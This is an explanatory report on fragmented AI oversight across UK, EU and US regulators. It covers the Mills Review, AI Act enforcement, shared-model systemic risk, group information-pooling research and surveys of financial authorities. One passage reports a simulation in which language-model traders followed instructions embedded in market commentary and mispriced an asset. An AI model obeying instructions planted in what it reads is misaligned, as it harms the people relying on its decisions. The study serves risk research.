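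The hearing also showed how hard it is for a regulator to spot issues that no regulator covers. The chair asked early on whether anything fell outside the responsibility of all three regulators, and Breeze said nothing came to mind immediately, although some AI chatbots and image generators did not fit squarely within the online safety rules. Later a member asked about disinformation that is harmful but legal. Breeze replied that Parliament had deliberately kept most of it out of Ofcom's remit and that he knew of no other British organisation that regulated it.

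The committee reached a harsher conclusion than its witnesses had. On 14 September 2026 it reported that existing law was not fit for purpose and left gaps between rules for particular sectors and harms, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The ICO had told the committee that the challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Both views can be true, because the ICO was speaking about its own field and the committee about all of them. The committee's main complaint about powers, according to its summary of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, is that British law mostly applies once somebody puts an AI system to use, which makes the system's users responsible rather than its designers. The committee wants a single AI regulator, whereas the regulators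 would prefer to coordinate better among themselves.

### The Mills Review and risks between firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, how AI could change retail finance, which serves ordinary customers. Mills consulted firms, consumer groups, academics and other regulators, and received 140 written submissions. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concluded that the FCA's rules remained sound for individual firms but that regulators might lack the tools to deal with harm that spreads between firms.

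The review grades uses of AI on five levels. At level 1 a person uses AI as a tool, and at level 5 the AI acts by itself within agreed limits while a person monitors it. Most of the FCA's rules work well at the lower levels. The rules that hold named senior managers responsible for what their firms do, for instance, apply without much difficulty up to level 3, where AI recommends and a person decides.

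Operational resilience rules, which require firms to keep important services running, become harder to apply at level 1. This can happen simply because many firms use the same few providers, even if they hand no decisions to AI. Each firm can still manage its own exposure at that level, but by level 4 Mills expects common points of failure that no firm can remove alone.

Mills describes three risks that the resilience rules for individual firms may not cover. An outage, security breach or decline in quality at one model provider could affect every firm that relies on it. Firms with similar models might make the same decisions at the same time, such as withdrawing a service from the same kind of customer. And regulators may not know how concentrated the supply of models and infrastructure has become until something goes wrong. Mills writes of these build-ups that "none of it is visible firm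 by firm". The review recommends that supervisors map shared dependencies, look for correlations between firms and test how their systems behave together under stress.

Mills also asks the FCA and other sector regulators to consider whether they need more powers against harm that cuts across firms. The regime for critical third parties can cover AI providers only if the Treasury designates them. Other AI companies fall outside the FCA's authority because they do not carry out regulated activities, even if they influence people's financial decisions. About 26 per cent of people in the FCA's consumer research trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Mills recommends that the FCA examine such tools within three to six months and then decide whether to ask the government to extend its authority.

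Mills wants the FCA to expand its AI Lab so that it can better assess models, and to build its own AI tools that could detect patterns across firms. These tools would need firms to supply timely data in a consistent form.

Much of the review is a forecast, and Mills often writes that a risk "may" appear. The submissions support the point about dependence, because firms reported relying on a few cloud companies and American models. They do not show how many firms use any one model, or how badly those firms would suffer without it. Even so, an FCA executive thinks the regulator could miss such a risk in its own sector, and it would have even less chance of spotting the same dependency in hospitals.

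### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained program at the core of a product, and a system is the finished product, such as a tool that scores loan applicants. As EU lawmakers passed the Act in 2024, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on most systems. (The name comes from product safety law, under which such authorities check that goods on sale are safe.)

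For a model with systemic risk in the Act's narrow sense, supervision works as follows:

1. **Classification.** A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets the threshold for high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also classify a model itself, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.
2. **Duties.** The developer must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the AI Office.
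3. **Information.** The AI Office can demand the developer's documents, such as its test results.
4. **Testing.** If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access, if necessary to the source code.
5. **Orders and fines.** The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

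The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's powers to enforce these duties. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, expect many disputes over classification, because companies can contest it. They point to Zalando and Amazon, which went to court over their classification as "very large" under EU law on online platforms. A court can correct the Commission's mistakes, but a rich company can also use a lawsuit to delay the stricter rules. Disputes seem most likely over models below the threshold of 10^25 operations, which Novelli and colleagues say is quickly becoming outdated as smaller models become more capable. The Commission can adjust the threshold, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

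Four kinds of body share the supervision, and only two of them can demand anything from a company directly.

| Body | Who works or sits there | What it can demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office | Commission staff | Documents about general-purpose models, and access to test them |
| Scientific panel | Independent experts chosen by the Commission | Nothing directly, but it can warn the AI Office and ask it to obtain information |
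| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Nothing; it coordinates the national authorities and advises the Commission |
| National market surveillance authorities | Officials of each member state | Documents and training data for high-risk systems, and source code as a last resort |

The EU AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are used in certain regulated products or for sensitive purposes that it lists, such as scoring people's creditworthiness. A country can have several market surveillance authorities, and for high-risk systems in banks the Act normally gives that role to the existing financial supervisor. Sector regulators therefore keep a large role in the EU as well.

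These bodies are supposed to share information with each other. If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its maker must report it to the authority in the country where it happened, which must notify the Commission. An authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for help, and the Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The national authorities also exchange experience through the AI Board. Novelli and colleagues call officials like those on the Board "double-tasked", because they take part in EU administration while working for a national ministry or agency.

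Member states can also call on the scientific panel's experts, though they may have to pay. This lets a small country consult specialists it could not afford to employ permanently. These arrangements should keep dispersed expertise from becoming fragmented, provided the authorities have enough trained people to notice problems and ask useful questions about them.

### Are the European authorities ready?

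In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people. Only some of them would be able to test models, because the plan included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists, and part of the office's job is to encourage the use of AI. AISI, with 100 or more technical staff, probably has more testers than the AI Office, although the AI Office has stronger powers.

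Many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. Later that year, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, citing delays in setting up the authorities as one reason. The Act requires these authorities to always have enough staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' funding and staff, which could eventually allow a comparison across agencies that the United States lacks.

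Each country also had to decide where to put the expertise. Novelli and colleagues compare three options. A new agency could recruit AI specialists but would take a long time to set up and would know little about particular industries. An existing regulator could start sooner and already has relevant experience. Banking supervisors, for example, have spent years checking banks' statistical models. But an existing regulator might concentrate on the sector it knows. Novelli and colleagues prefer a "competence center" inside an existing authority, which would bring lawyers and computer scientists together for particular cases.

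Novelli and colleagues use Germany to show how scattered expertise can be within one member state. The federal office for information security has technical skill but does not cover every regulatory question. The network regulator has a broad remit but may lack AI specialists. The state data-protection authorities know privacy law best, and the financial supervisor has experience with machine learning in banks. Novelli and colleagues would attach the new centre to the financial supervisor or the network regulator, and they warn that technical staff may be hard to recruit.

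Training for AI supervisors has begun. UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025) comes from an EU-funded project with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure to develop their skills. It collects papers from experts who met in Paris in May 2025 and reports that networks in which authorities learn from one another have sped up their preparations. One of the papers, by Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, suggests that new supervisors begin by choosing somebody to lead the work and keeping a library of past cases. These are very early steps for authorities that were due to be in place within months of the meeting. However, the project was designed to help supervisors rather than survey them, so it does not show how many were still at that stage.

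In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving more AI supervision to Brussels, in amendments known as the digital omnibus. The 2024 AI Act already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The proposal would make the AI Office the only supervisor of most such systems and extend its remit to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. This was the Commission's opening position in its negotiations with Parliament and the member states. Under the proposal, the largest developers would not have to deal with many national authorities, and those authorities would not each have to hire people to examine the same products. A bank that builds a loan tool on another company's model would still answer to a national authority, while the AI Office supervised the model.

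### Britain and the EU compared

Suppose a bank's loan tool wrongly rejects some applicants because of a fault in the general-purpose model it uses. In the EU the tool counts as high-risk, so the national financial supervisor can demand the bank's documents. If the supervisor needs to examine the model itself, it can turn to the AI Office, which can require the developer to open the model to testing. In Britain the FCA can question the bank and the EHRC can investigate discrimination. AISI may well have the best people to find the fault, but neither the developer nor AISI has to help the regulators unless another law, such as data-protection law, requires it.

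The British arrangement may still work faster, because AISI already has models, computers and a large technical team, and a developer that wants good relations with the government has reason to cooperate. If a developer refuses access, however, the AI Office can insist on it. AISI's main weakness is its lack of powers. The EU's is more likely to be a shortage of trained staff, especially in the national authorities.

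Neither Britain nor the EU has a body that can easily see how many sectors depend on the same model. The ICO covers the whole British economy, but only where personal data is involved, and AISI can study a model without learning who has bought it. The AI Office should hear about serious incidents with high-risk systems in every member state, but a hospital tool that only summarises notes may not count as high-risk. The Office also has reason to ask how many business customers a model has, because this number is one of the AI Act's criteria for systemic risk, but the total would not show how many of those customers are hospitals, banks or power companies, or whether they have another model to fall back on.

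## How can scattered expertise hide a systemic risk?

Regulators usually judge AI by what it could do to the sector they oversee. Each can do this well while the government as a whole misjudges a systemic risk, because the size of that risk depends on how failures in different sectors are connected.

### A dependency that no sector's file reveals

Suppose that the regulators of banking, hospitals, electricity, telecommunications and transport each estimate the chance that an AI failure will disrupt their sector in a given year, and each correctly puts it at 2 per cent. The government still cannot work out from these estimates how likely it is that all five sectors will be disrupted together.

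If five sectors each have a 2 per cent chance of disruption and use unrelated systems that fail independently, the chance that all five are disrupted together is 0.02^5, or about 3 in a billion. If one model underlies all five and only its failure ever disrupts them, that chance is 2 per cent. The regulators' files look the same in both cases because the risk within each sector is 2 per cent either way.

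| Cause of the failures | Each regulator's estimate | Chance that all five sectors fail | Chance that at least one fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate systems | 2% | about 3 in a billion | 9.6% |
| Half shared, half separate | 2% | about 1% | 5.9% |
| One shared model | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Even if a shared fault accounts for only a twentieth of each sector's risk, the chance that all five fail together is about 1 in 1,000, roughly 300,000 times higher than if the sectors used separate systems.

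When sectors use separate systems, at least one fails about once in ten years. A shared model fails only about once in fifty years, but every sector then fails at once. A government that counted only the years with failures could therefore think for decades that the shared model was safer. The average number of sectors that fail per year is the same in every row of the table, so the shared model is worse only if five failures at once do more harm than five spread over time. They probably do, because a hospital that loses its software copes better when the telephones and the payment system still work.

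Sector regulators could ask every firm for a list of its AI suppliers and compare the lists. This would help with outages, since customers of one provider lose service together. It would help less when different models make similar mistakes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the risk that one widely used model fails from the risk that several different models fail in the same way.

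Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found signs that models from rival companies can behave alike. They gave seven language models 64 invented situations in a financial market and recorded how much each model would buy or sell. Any sensible trader responds to the gap between an asset's price and its value, so they removed the part of each model's trading that this gap explained. They then compared the remaining behaviour in all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs behaved more alike, and whether both models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference.

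This similarity limits how much safety a market gains from using many models. If each model's remaining behaviour has variance σ², and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average over N models is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Adding models shrinks the part of the variance that is divided by N but does not change ρσ². In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would have removed only about half of the variance. But seven models are a small sample, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of sharing a provider. The 21 pairs of models also overlap, which makes the statistics look more certain than they are.

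Ross and colleagues also let copies of one model trade in a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value. In another run, they all read commentary asserting that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Once AI traders made up the whole market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also instructed the models to trade on the lower figure, so part of this result may be obedience rather than shared misjudgement. A supervisor who tested any of these models alone, with accurate information, would still have found that it traded well.

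Software engineers met a similar problem long before language models. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. People with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Eastern Eye reports that Moody's suggests banks can reduce their dependence on one AI company by using several providers or open-source models. That should protect a bank against an outage, but it may offer less protection against errors the models share. Finding those errors requires testing the models side by side, which few sector regulators can do.

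Sharing a model can still be a sensible choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan, who began the formal study of "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021, showed that an algorithm can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than a mix of less accurate judges would, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains. But Raghavan has since questioned some objections to monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Hedden doubt that it makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and they warn against a quick comparison with single-crop farming. Their doubts are mainly about fairness to individuals, so they aren't a reason to think a simultaneous breakdown is less likely. They do give regulators a reason to ask what a shared model would replace before discouraging it.

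### Data that cannot be added up

To work out which row of the table describes a real economy, somebody would have to combine the regulators' data, which may not measure the same things. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that even financial authorities define AI differently. Some use the definitions of the OECD or the AI Act, others have their own, and a few have none. Firms also classify their models differently. If two banks buy and modify the same model, one may report it as "third-party" and the other as "internally developed".

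Suppose ten banks adapt the same purchased model and six of them report it as their own. The banking supervisor's records will show four banks that depend on the supplier, although all ten do. Suppose also that the hospital regulator counts only software that qualifies as a medical device, and the energy regulator counts contracts rather than companies. Adding the three totals would then produce a meaningless number, even though every firm and regulator had followed the rules of its own survey.

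Many financial authorities learn about AI failures from general reports of cyberattacks and operational problems, and the Financial Stability Board found that AI's role can be hard to identify in them. If the same model failure affected a bank and a hospital, the bank might log it as a software outage and the hospital as a delay in sending patients home.

The Board recommends more consistent definitions and more data sharing between a country's authorities. Common definitions would make totals comparable but would need regular revision as the technology changed. In October 2025, the Board also observed that financial firms seemed to make only limited use of generative AI in critical functions. Whether a function is critical still matters, because a hundred firms that use one model to draft emails pose much less systemic risk than ten that use it to approve payments.

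### Testers who do not know the hospital

The Financial Stability Board says that to judge how critical an AI service is, an authority needs to understand how the service fits into a firm's operations and how far the whole sector depends on the same providers, models and training data. Testing units such as CAISI and AISI have most of the knowledge about how the model itself behaves.

In a hypothetical case, a testing unit finds that when a model summarizes very long documents, it leaves out the final paragraph about once in 500 summaries. The testers are checking whether the model will help with weapons and cyberattacks, so they record the flaw as minor. A hospital inspector would know that some hospitals list a patient's allergies at the end of the notes, and a bank supervisor would know that the last pages of a loan contract may say when the bank can demand early repayment. But the inspector,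 who has never tested the model, sees only a few summaries without allergies and blames the hospital's staff.

In this example, the testers do not know that the flaw is worth reporting, and the inspector does not know to ask about it. A list of known flaws would help only if the testers included the ones they thought trivial. Regular contact between testers and inspectors, like that which Ofcom and the ICO described having with AISI, makes each side more likely to recognise what the other needs. The Financial Stability Board's evidence shows only that authorities find these judgements difficult, not that a dangerous flaw has been missed.

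### Failures that pass from one sector to the next

A failure can also spread between sectors that have no AI supplier in common. Borgogno and Perrazzelli, who have written about cooperation between market authorities, use telecommunications as an example. Many AI tools need a reliable network, so a network fault can stop them throughout the economy. Conversely, AI systems that work with many connected devices may overload the network when they malfunction.

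Suppose a system managing millions of smart electricity meters malfunctions and floods the network with messages. AI tools in hospitals and banks slow down or stop because they rely on that network to reach distant data centres. The energy regulator records faulty meters, the telecommunications regulator records congestion, and the health regulator records a software outage with an external cause. All three reports are accurate, but somebody has to arrange them by time to discover that the trouble started with the meters. A list of AI suppliers would not help, since the hospitals and the electricity company may use different models.

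Speed makes such a chain harder to follow. Danielsson, in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, expects AI to compress financial crises that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. AI systems at different banks watch the same markets, and each may treat the others' sales as confirmation of trouble and sell faster. Danielsson also doubts that supervisors' current indicators, which are based on past crises and practices, will detect new forms of risk. These predictions are about finance, where institutions can act within seconds and see each other's effect on prices. Failures in hospitals or power companies may spread more slowly, which would give agencies more time to share information.

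### Risks that belong to nobody's mandate

An agency may also fail to address a risk because the law does not clearly make the agency responsible for it. The harmful but legal disinformation that Breeze described to Parliament is the clearest example.

American bank supervision is a less clear case. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that US federal banking agencies spent much of 2026 excluding AI agents from their guidance. State attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction. But in October, the Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors were asking banks what limits they placed on AI agents, how they monitored them and how they could shut them down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Written guidance is therefore an unreliable sign of what supervisors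 examine. The gap is more likely to lie outside the banks. An agent run by a company that neither is a bank nor works for one could still damage a bank, and the supervisors could not put the same questions to that company.

Borgogno and Perrazzelli are more concerned with AI issues that fall within several mandates at once. Their main example is the sale of financial services with AI that analyses personal data, including data from connected devices:

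- Financial supervisors have to consider the stability of the financial system and the exploitation of customers.
- Data-protection authorities deal with the systematic use of personal data.
- Competition agencies look for collusion and for powerful firms that shut out rivals.
- Intellectual-property offices handle copyright and patents in the models and their training material.
- Telecommunications authorities oversee the networks that the services run on.

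Borgogno and Perrazzelli argue that no authority can realistically deal with all of this alone. Authorities have limited resources and put their core duties ahead of exploratory work on new technology. If they work separately, they may duplicate effort and leave companies unsure what the law requires. Companies may also take greater risks if they think authorities know too little to intervene. Borgogno and Perrazzelli therefore want authorities to exchange knowledge, data and tools regularly, first within each country and then across borders.

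Borgogno and Perrazzelli's argument explains duplicated work and inconsistent rules better than an unseen risk. Overlapping mandates can even help, because if five authorities have reason to look at a product, one may notice something the other four miss. Overlap hides a risk when every authority sees a part too small to act on, or when each assumes that another is dealing with it. Borgogno and Perrazzelli rely mainly on the authorities' legal duties and existing schemes for cooperation, which show that overlap could hide a risk but not how often it does.

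### Five clues or one?

Agencies can also miss a danger that each of them has partly seen. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a widely used model has a dangerous flaw. Five agencies each hold one clue, and each clue is three times as likely to appear if the flaw exists as if it doesn't.

Before any clue, the odds that the flaw is real are 1 to 99. One clue triples the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 per cent. An agency with one clue would reasonably turn to more urgent matters. All five clues together multiply the original odds by 3^5, which makes them 243 to 99, a probability of about 71 per cent.

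This holds only if the clues are independent, meaning that once somebody knows whether the flaw is real, learning of one clue does not make another more or less likely. If all five agencies took their clue from the same vendor's report, the government has only one clue, and the probability that the flaw is real stays near 3 per cent. With two independent clues it would be 8 per cent, with three 21 per cent, and with four 45 per cent.

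Collecting the five files in one office is therefore not enough, because the office also needs people who can judge whether the evidence in them is independent. An official who mistakes copies for separate evidence will raise an alarm over a flaw that probably does not exist, while one who makes the opposite mistake will dismiss a flaw that is more likely real than not. With AI, this judgment is partly technical, since two laboratories may have used the same set of test questions, or two products with different names may run on the same model.

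The agencies also have to share their clues, not only their conclusions. If each reports "about 3 per cent" and a coordinator takes the average, the answer is still about 3 per cent. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example from a criminal case. Three people know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact in the suspect's favour. Each has two facts against the suspect and one for, so all three would vote guilty. If they pooled what they knew, they would have three facts in the suspect's favour and only two against. The vote in effect counts the two incriminating facts three times. People often fail to correct for such repetition, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* suggests this is one reason groups make poor use of what their members know.

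Law and secrecy may prevent agencies from exchanging the underlying evidence. Danielsson complains that financial authorities work in "narrow and jealously guarded silos" and that restrictions on sharing data stop authorities in different countries from building a common AI system. Danielsson proposes getting round this with federated learning, in which each authority trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This could reveal patterns that no authority would find alone. But checking whether two authorities' data came from the same source could become harder, because neither would see the other's records.

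### Groups that fail to combine what they know

Psychologists have studied this difficulty in small groups for decades. In a "hidden profile" task, each member's facts favour a poor choice, and the group can recognise the best choice only by pooling them.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students read descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of both. In some groups, every member read the full descriptions. In the others, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. In some of these groups, each member also saw all four of B's good points but only one of the bad ones, which made B look better. The four members together still had every fact, and the experimenters warned them that others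 in the group might know things they did not.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose A. Only seven of the 38 groups with scattered information (18 per cent) did, and each of those seven had at least two members who favoured A before the discussion. Where the information favoured B, discussion made matters slightly worse, as the share of members preferring B rose from 61 per cent to 75 per cent. After discussion, members of the groups with scattered information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all known from the start.

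Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one of them knows.

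Later experiments suggest that the problem persists even without poor discussion or conflicting interests. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups usually still chose the worse option when their members had the same goals and could earn money by choosing well. *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* replaced live discussion with a written one. Participants first received partial information about job candidates, then read a discussion that contained all the facts. They still hardly ever found the best candidate, apparently because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed. This suggests that sending every agency the complete file may come too late if each has already decided that the model is safe.

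Lu and colleagues combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was scattered among members than when every member had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups typically talked longer and spent more of the discussion on what everyone already knew.

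### From student groups to agencies

We cannot use the figure of eight times to estimate how often agencies fail, because researchers design hidden profiles so that the facts everybody knows suggest the wrong answer. In ordinary work, these facts often suggest the right answer. AI oversight could still resemble a hidden profile. Every regulator might know that a model had passed its developer's tests and worked well for a year, while each also knew of one odd incident that nobody else had heard about.

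Agencies have some advantages over groups of students, since they can keep written records, take weeks over a question and order new tests. But they also face barriers to sharing information that the students, who sat in one room and could tell each other everything, did not. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* describes how technical and policy barriers limited what US agencies shared before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that a meeting is enough to combine what agencies know, but they are weak evidence about how much would be lost.

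Research on teams also suggests what might help. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of almost 4,800 groups and found that groups that shared more information performed better. They note recurring doubts about how far such findings apply outside hidden-profile tasks, in which members must pool what each of them knows to find the best answer, but the link held for every type of task they compared. Structured discussion and cooperation encouraged sharing, while differences between members discouraged it. This is a problem for agencies, since a meeting of AI testers, bank supervisors and hospital inspectors is useful because they know different things.

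Groups also shared more information when their task had a demonstrably correct answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested this with a murder mystery in which some groups were told they had enough evidence to solve the case and others were told they did not. Testers can check whether a model drops the last paragraph of a long document, but whether it poses a systemic risk is largely a matter of judgement. Agencies might therefore pool their knowledge more successfully if they first broke the broad question into smaller, testable ones.

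People also pool scattered information better when they already know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked small groups to identify the suspect in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everybody had the same clues, because they mostly added up their opinions. When each member had different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they exchanged the clues themselves. If officials behave the same way, agencies that work together regularly will pool evidence better than agencies that first meet during an emergency.

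Better sharing also creates more work for the agencies that receive the information. After US intelligence agencies began to share more, the FBI was receiving well over 100 separate feeds of data on crime and terrorism and had difficulty ensuring that its analysts could make sense of them all, according to Senate hearing records published by the Federation of American Scientists (2010). If five regulators sent each other every report of an AI incident, each would have about five times as much to read but no more people able to judge it.

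## What have surveys and document studies measured?

The hidden-profile experiments show how small groups lose information, but they offer little evidence about government agencies. Four studies examined agencies more directly. One covers US federal documents, two cover financial authorities around the world, and one covers British regulators. Together, the studies recorded what agencies write about AI, what data they collect and what they think they lack.

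### Attention in US federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares what the US government has written about AI with where experts think AI could do the most harm. It uses 684 federal documents, dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre. The documents include proposals as well as enacted laws, so the results show what legislators and officials paid attention to, not which rules are in force.

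An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document's coverage of 14 sectors and 24 risks. A score of 1 meant no mention, and 2 meant a brief one. A 3 required a description of specific measures, usually over several sentences or a paragraph. The researchers chose this model after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents, a small sample for checking a method that produced the roughly 26,000 scores behind the results.

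Hung and colleagues measure coverage by breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a sector or risk. Depth is the share of those mentions that score a 3, meaning the document treats the subject in detail. Finance, for example, appears in 93 documents (a breadth of 14 per cent), and 36 of them treat it in detail (a depth of 39 per cent).

| Sector or risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detail | Depth |
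| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National security | 415 | 61% | 282 | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 269 | 69% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 67 | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 36 | 39% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |

Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact with each other. They include collusion and failures that cascade from one system to the next, and are the closest of the 24 risks to systemic risk. Only one document in six years covered them in detail. New rules could also take a while, since some of the laws in the collection took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and the slowest took 664 days. The 24 risks do not include shared dependency, where many organisations rely on the same model, so the study cannot show how much attention the government has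 paid to it.

### Comparing attention with vulnerability

The expert ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts run in three rounds in late 2025. In each round, the experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw what the others had written and could change their minds. They rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. Across most risks, they rated information (which includes media and telecommunications), finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Finance received a median rating of 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks.

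Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts' probability estimates summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and the same must be true of the sector ratings. The experts also came from many countries, so their views may not fit American banks and hospitals exactly. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

To compare the two sets of data, Hung and colleagues first convert each vulnerability rating to a scale from 0 to 1. They then take all the documents that mention a given risk and work out what share of them also mention the sector. The "attention divergence" is the difference:

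divergence = (rating − 1)/4 − sector share.

For example, the experts gave fraud in finance a 5, which converts to 1. Of the documents that mention fraud, 20 per cent also mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The paper's appendix swaps the definition of fraud with that of weapons and cyberattacks. If the scoring model used the swapped definitions, the 20 per cent figure would describe the wrong risk. The error may equally affect only the printed table.

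A second version of the score also accounts for depth. It replaces the sector share *s* with √(*s* × *d*′), where *d*′ = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. The 0.1 gives brief mentions some weight. Suppose 40 per cent of the documents mentioning both fraud and finance went into detail. Then *d*′ would be 0.46, the coverage √(0.2 × 0.46), or about 0.30, and the divergence about 0.70. If none did, the divergence would rise to about 0.86.

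Each sector has 24 divergences, one for each risk. Hung and colleagues square them, average the squares and take the square root, which gives extra weight to large gaps. For example, a sector with a divergence of 0.8 for half the risks and 0 for the rest would score 0.57, while a sector with 0.4 for every risk would score 0.4, although both have the same average. Finance has the largest score on breadth alone. When the score includes depth, the two largest scores are those of finance and health care.

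The scores are useful only for ranking sectors. An expert's rating and a share of documents measure different things, so a divergence of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of the necessary oversight is missing. Not every document about fraud needs to mention banks. Most divergences are positive because the experts gave most sectors medium or high ratings, while most documents deal with only a few sectors.

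Hung and colleagues also caution that thin coverage in AI documents does not prove weak oversight. AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and finance and health care have many such laws. For example, a general rule on how banks must manage their suppliers also covers AI suppliers, but it would not normally be in the archive. State laws and secret documents are missing as well, and a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order.

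The results are even less informative about expertise, because a regulator with excellent testers may publish less than an agency with none. Hung and colleagues come closest to addressing fragmentation when they note that some documents on cybersecurity call on several departments to coordinate without assigning responsibilities to any of them. They do not say how many documents do this, but it would be worth counting.

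### What financial authorities collect

Surveys of financial authorities give a better idea of what officials know. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) contains the full results of the 2026 Cambridge survey. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 628 organisations answered online, including 130 central banks, regulators and other authorities. About 120 of the authorities answered a question about the data they collect on AI in the financial industry.

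| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plan to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much firms use AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 9% | 42% | 50% |
| Market correlations that AI causes | 5% | 37% | 57% |
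| Discrimination and bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |

Two rows directly concern systemic risk. Only 21 authorities collected data on dependence on AI suppliers, and only six on whether AI makes markets move together. Just over half of the authorities will have supplier data by early 2028 if all those that plan to collect it do so.

The survey counts authorities rather than countries, which could make the gap look wider than it is. Suppose a country has a central bank, a securities regulator and an insurance regulator, and the central bank collects data on AI suppliers for all three. The two regulators would answer that they have no plan to collect such data, although they can use the central bank's. The survey results would look the same if the central bank did not share its data and the two regulators had none.

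The firms' answers show why data on suppliers matter. The most widely used suppliers were OpenAI (76 per cent of the firms), Google (57 per cent) and Anthropic (35 per cent). Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who contributed to the report, calculate that five companies supply over 80 per cent of the foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) used by all respondents. But respondents could name several suppliers, so some of OpenAI's users may have another company's model to fall back on.

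Many authorities rely on the same companies as the firms they supervise. OpenAI supplied 48 per cent of the authorities, Microsoft 26 per cent and Google 22 per cent. A failure at OpenAI could disrupt a bank and slow down its supervisor at the same time, if the supervisor uses the model for more than routine office work. Twenty-four per cent of authorities used no foundation model, compared with 5 per cent of firms. These authorities would keep working through an outage, but their staff have less everyday experience of how the models behave.

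### How authorities use AI themselves

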